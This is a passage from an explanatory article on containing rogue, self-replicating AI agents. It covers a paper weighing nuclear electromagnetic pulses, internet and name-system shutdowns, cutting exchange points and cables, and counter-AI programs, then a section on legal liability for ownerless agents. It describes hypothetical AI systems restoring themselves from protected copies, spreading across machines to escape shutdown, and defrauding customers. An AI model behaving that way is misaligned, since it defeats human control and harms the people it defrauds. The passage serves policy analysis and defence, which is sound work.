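A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which near its peak strength can send damaging voltages through unprotected electronics. But a building with metal walls and no windows might cut the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection. The strongest part of the pulse would also cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take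 about 150 explosions.

Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. The pulses could also destroy power grids that people needed to survive and fight back, while the AI restored itself from a protected copy. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but nobody has the authority or means to do it alone. Many of the companies that carry its main traffic are outside the United States. Shutting down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be easier, since nine of its 12 main operators are American, but it might not stop a capable AI, which could use the numerical addresses directly. Other computers also store copies of the system's records.

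Cutting physical connections would be harder still. The internet has over 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchange points and the main groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes. A shutdown would also interrupt banks, emergency services and efforts to coordinate the response. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the rogue AI, and people would still have to remove it from each machine.

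Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work, though still speculative. One kind would copy itself across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete the rogue AI. Defenders could run such a program on entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. But a program able to spread, adapt and defeat a sophisticated AI might also be hard to control, and tight restrictions might make it too weak to win.

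None of the three measures is reliable, so Vermeer puts more emphasis on prevention and on agreeing plans with other countries before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his paper gives no reason to think that a smaller population would be unstoppable. If several hundred agents were running spam businesses on rented machines, hosting companies, payment services and police could do a great deal to stop them without involving the internet's exchange points.

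### Who is liable when no operator remains

Air and colleagues warn that replicating agents could become a population "that no one owns". People harmed by them would then struggle to find anyone to sue. The law doesn't treat an agent as a person or a company, so a court can't fine or imprison it, and the people connected with it may have little control over it.

If the builder of the money-making blog agent dies and the agent later starts to defraud its customers, a victim could seek compensation from the builder's estate. The victim would have to find out who built the agent and might have to show that the builder should have foreseen the fraud. That would be easier to show if the builder had told the agent to make money by any means than if the builder had set spending limits and forbidden deception.

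The agent's own money might cover the losses, but a court can't take it from a wallet that only the agent controls. The court could order an exchange to hold the money if the agent tried to convert it there. If the agent sends part of its profits to its builder, those payments could lead investigators to the builder or, if the builder has died, to whoever inherited the builder's wallet.

The case against the model's developer depends partly on whether the developer could have intervened. A company that kept selling the agent access to its model after a credible warning would have to justify that decision. Moonshot would be in a stronger position if the agent ran on downloaded K3 weights, because its licence requires users to obey the law and the company couldn't have withdrawn the copy. A victim might still argue that Moonshot should have foreseen the misuse when it published the model, but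 it would be difficult to prove that a particular safeguard would have prevented the fraud.

A hosting company is usually easier to find than the builder and has more control than the developer of an open model. It also receives rent from the agent. Holding it responsible for every crime on its machines would be harsh, since it can't inspect everything its customers do, but it has less excuse once someone reports a specific machine. The owner of a hacked computer, by contrast, neither agreed to host the agent nor made money from it.

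Governments could avoid some of these disputes by requiring a named person or company to take responsibility for any agent that rents a machine. They could also require a deposit or insurance that would remain available if the builder died. Hosts would then have to switch off an agent once nobody was responsible for it, even if it was still paying its rent. The rule wouldn't help with agents on hacked machines or hosts in countries without it.
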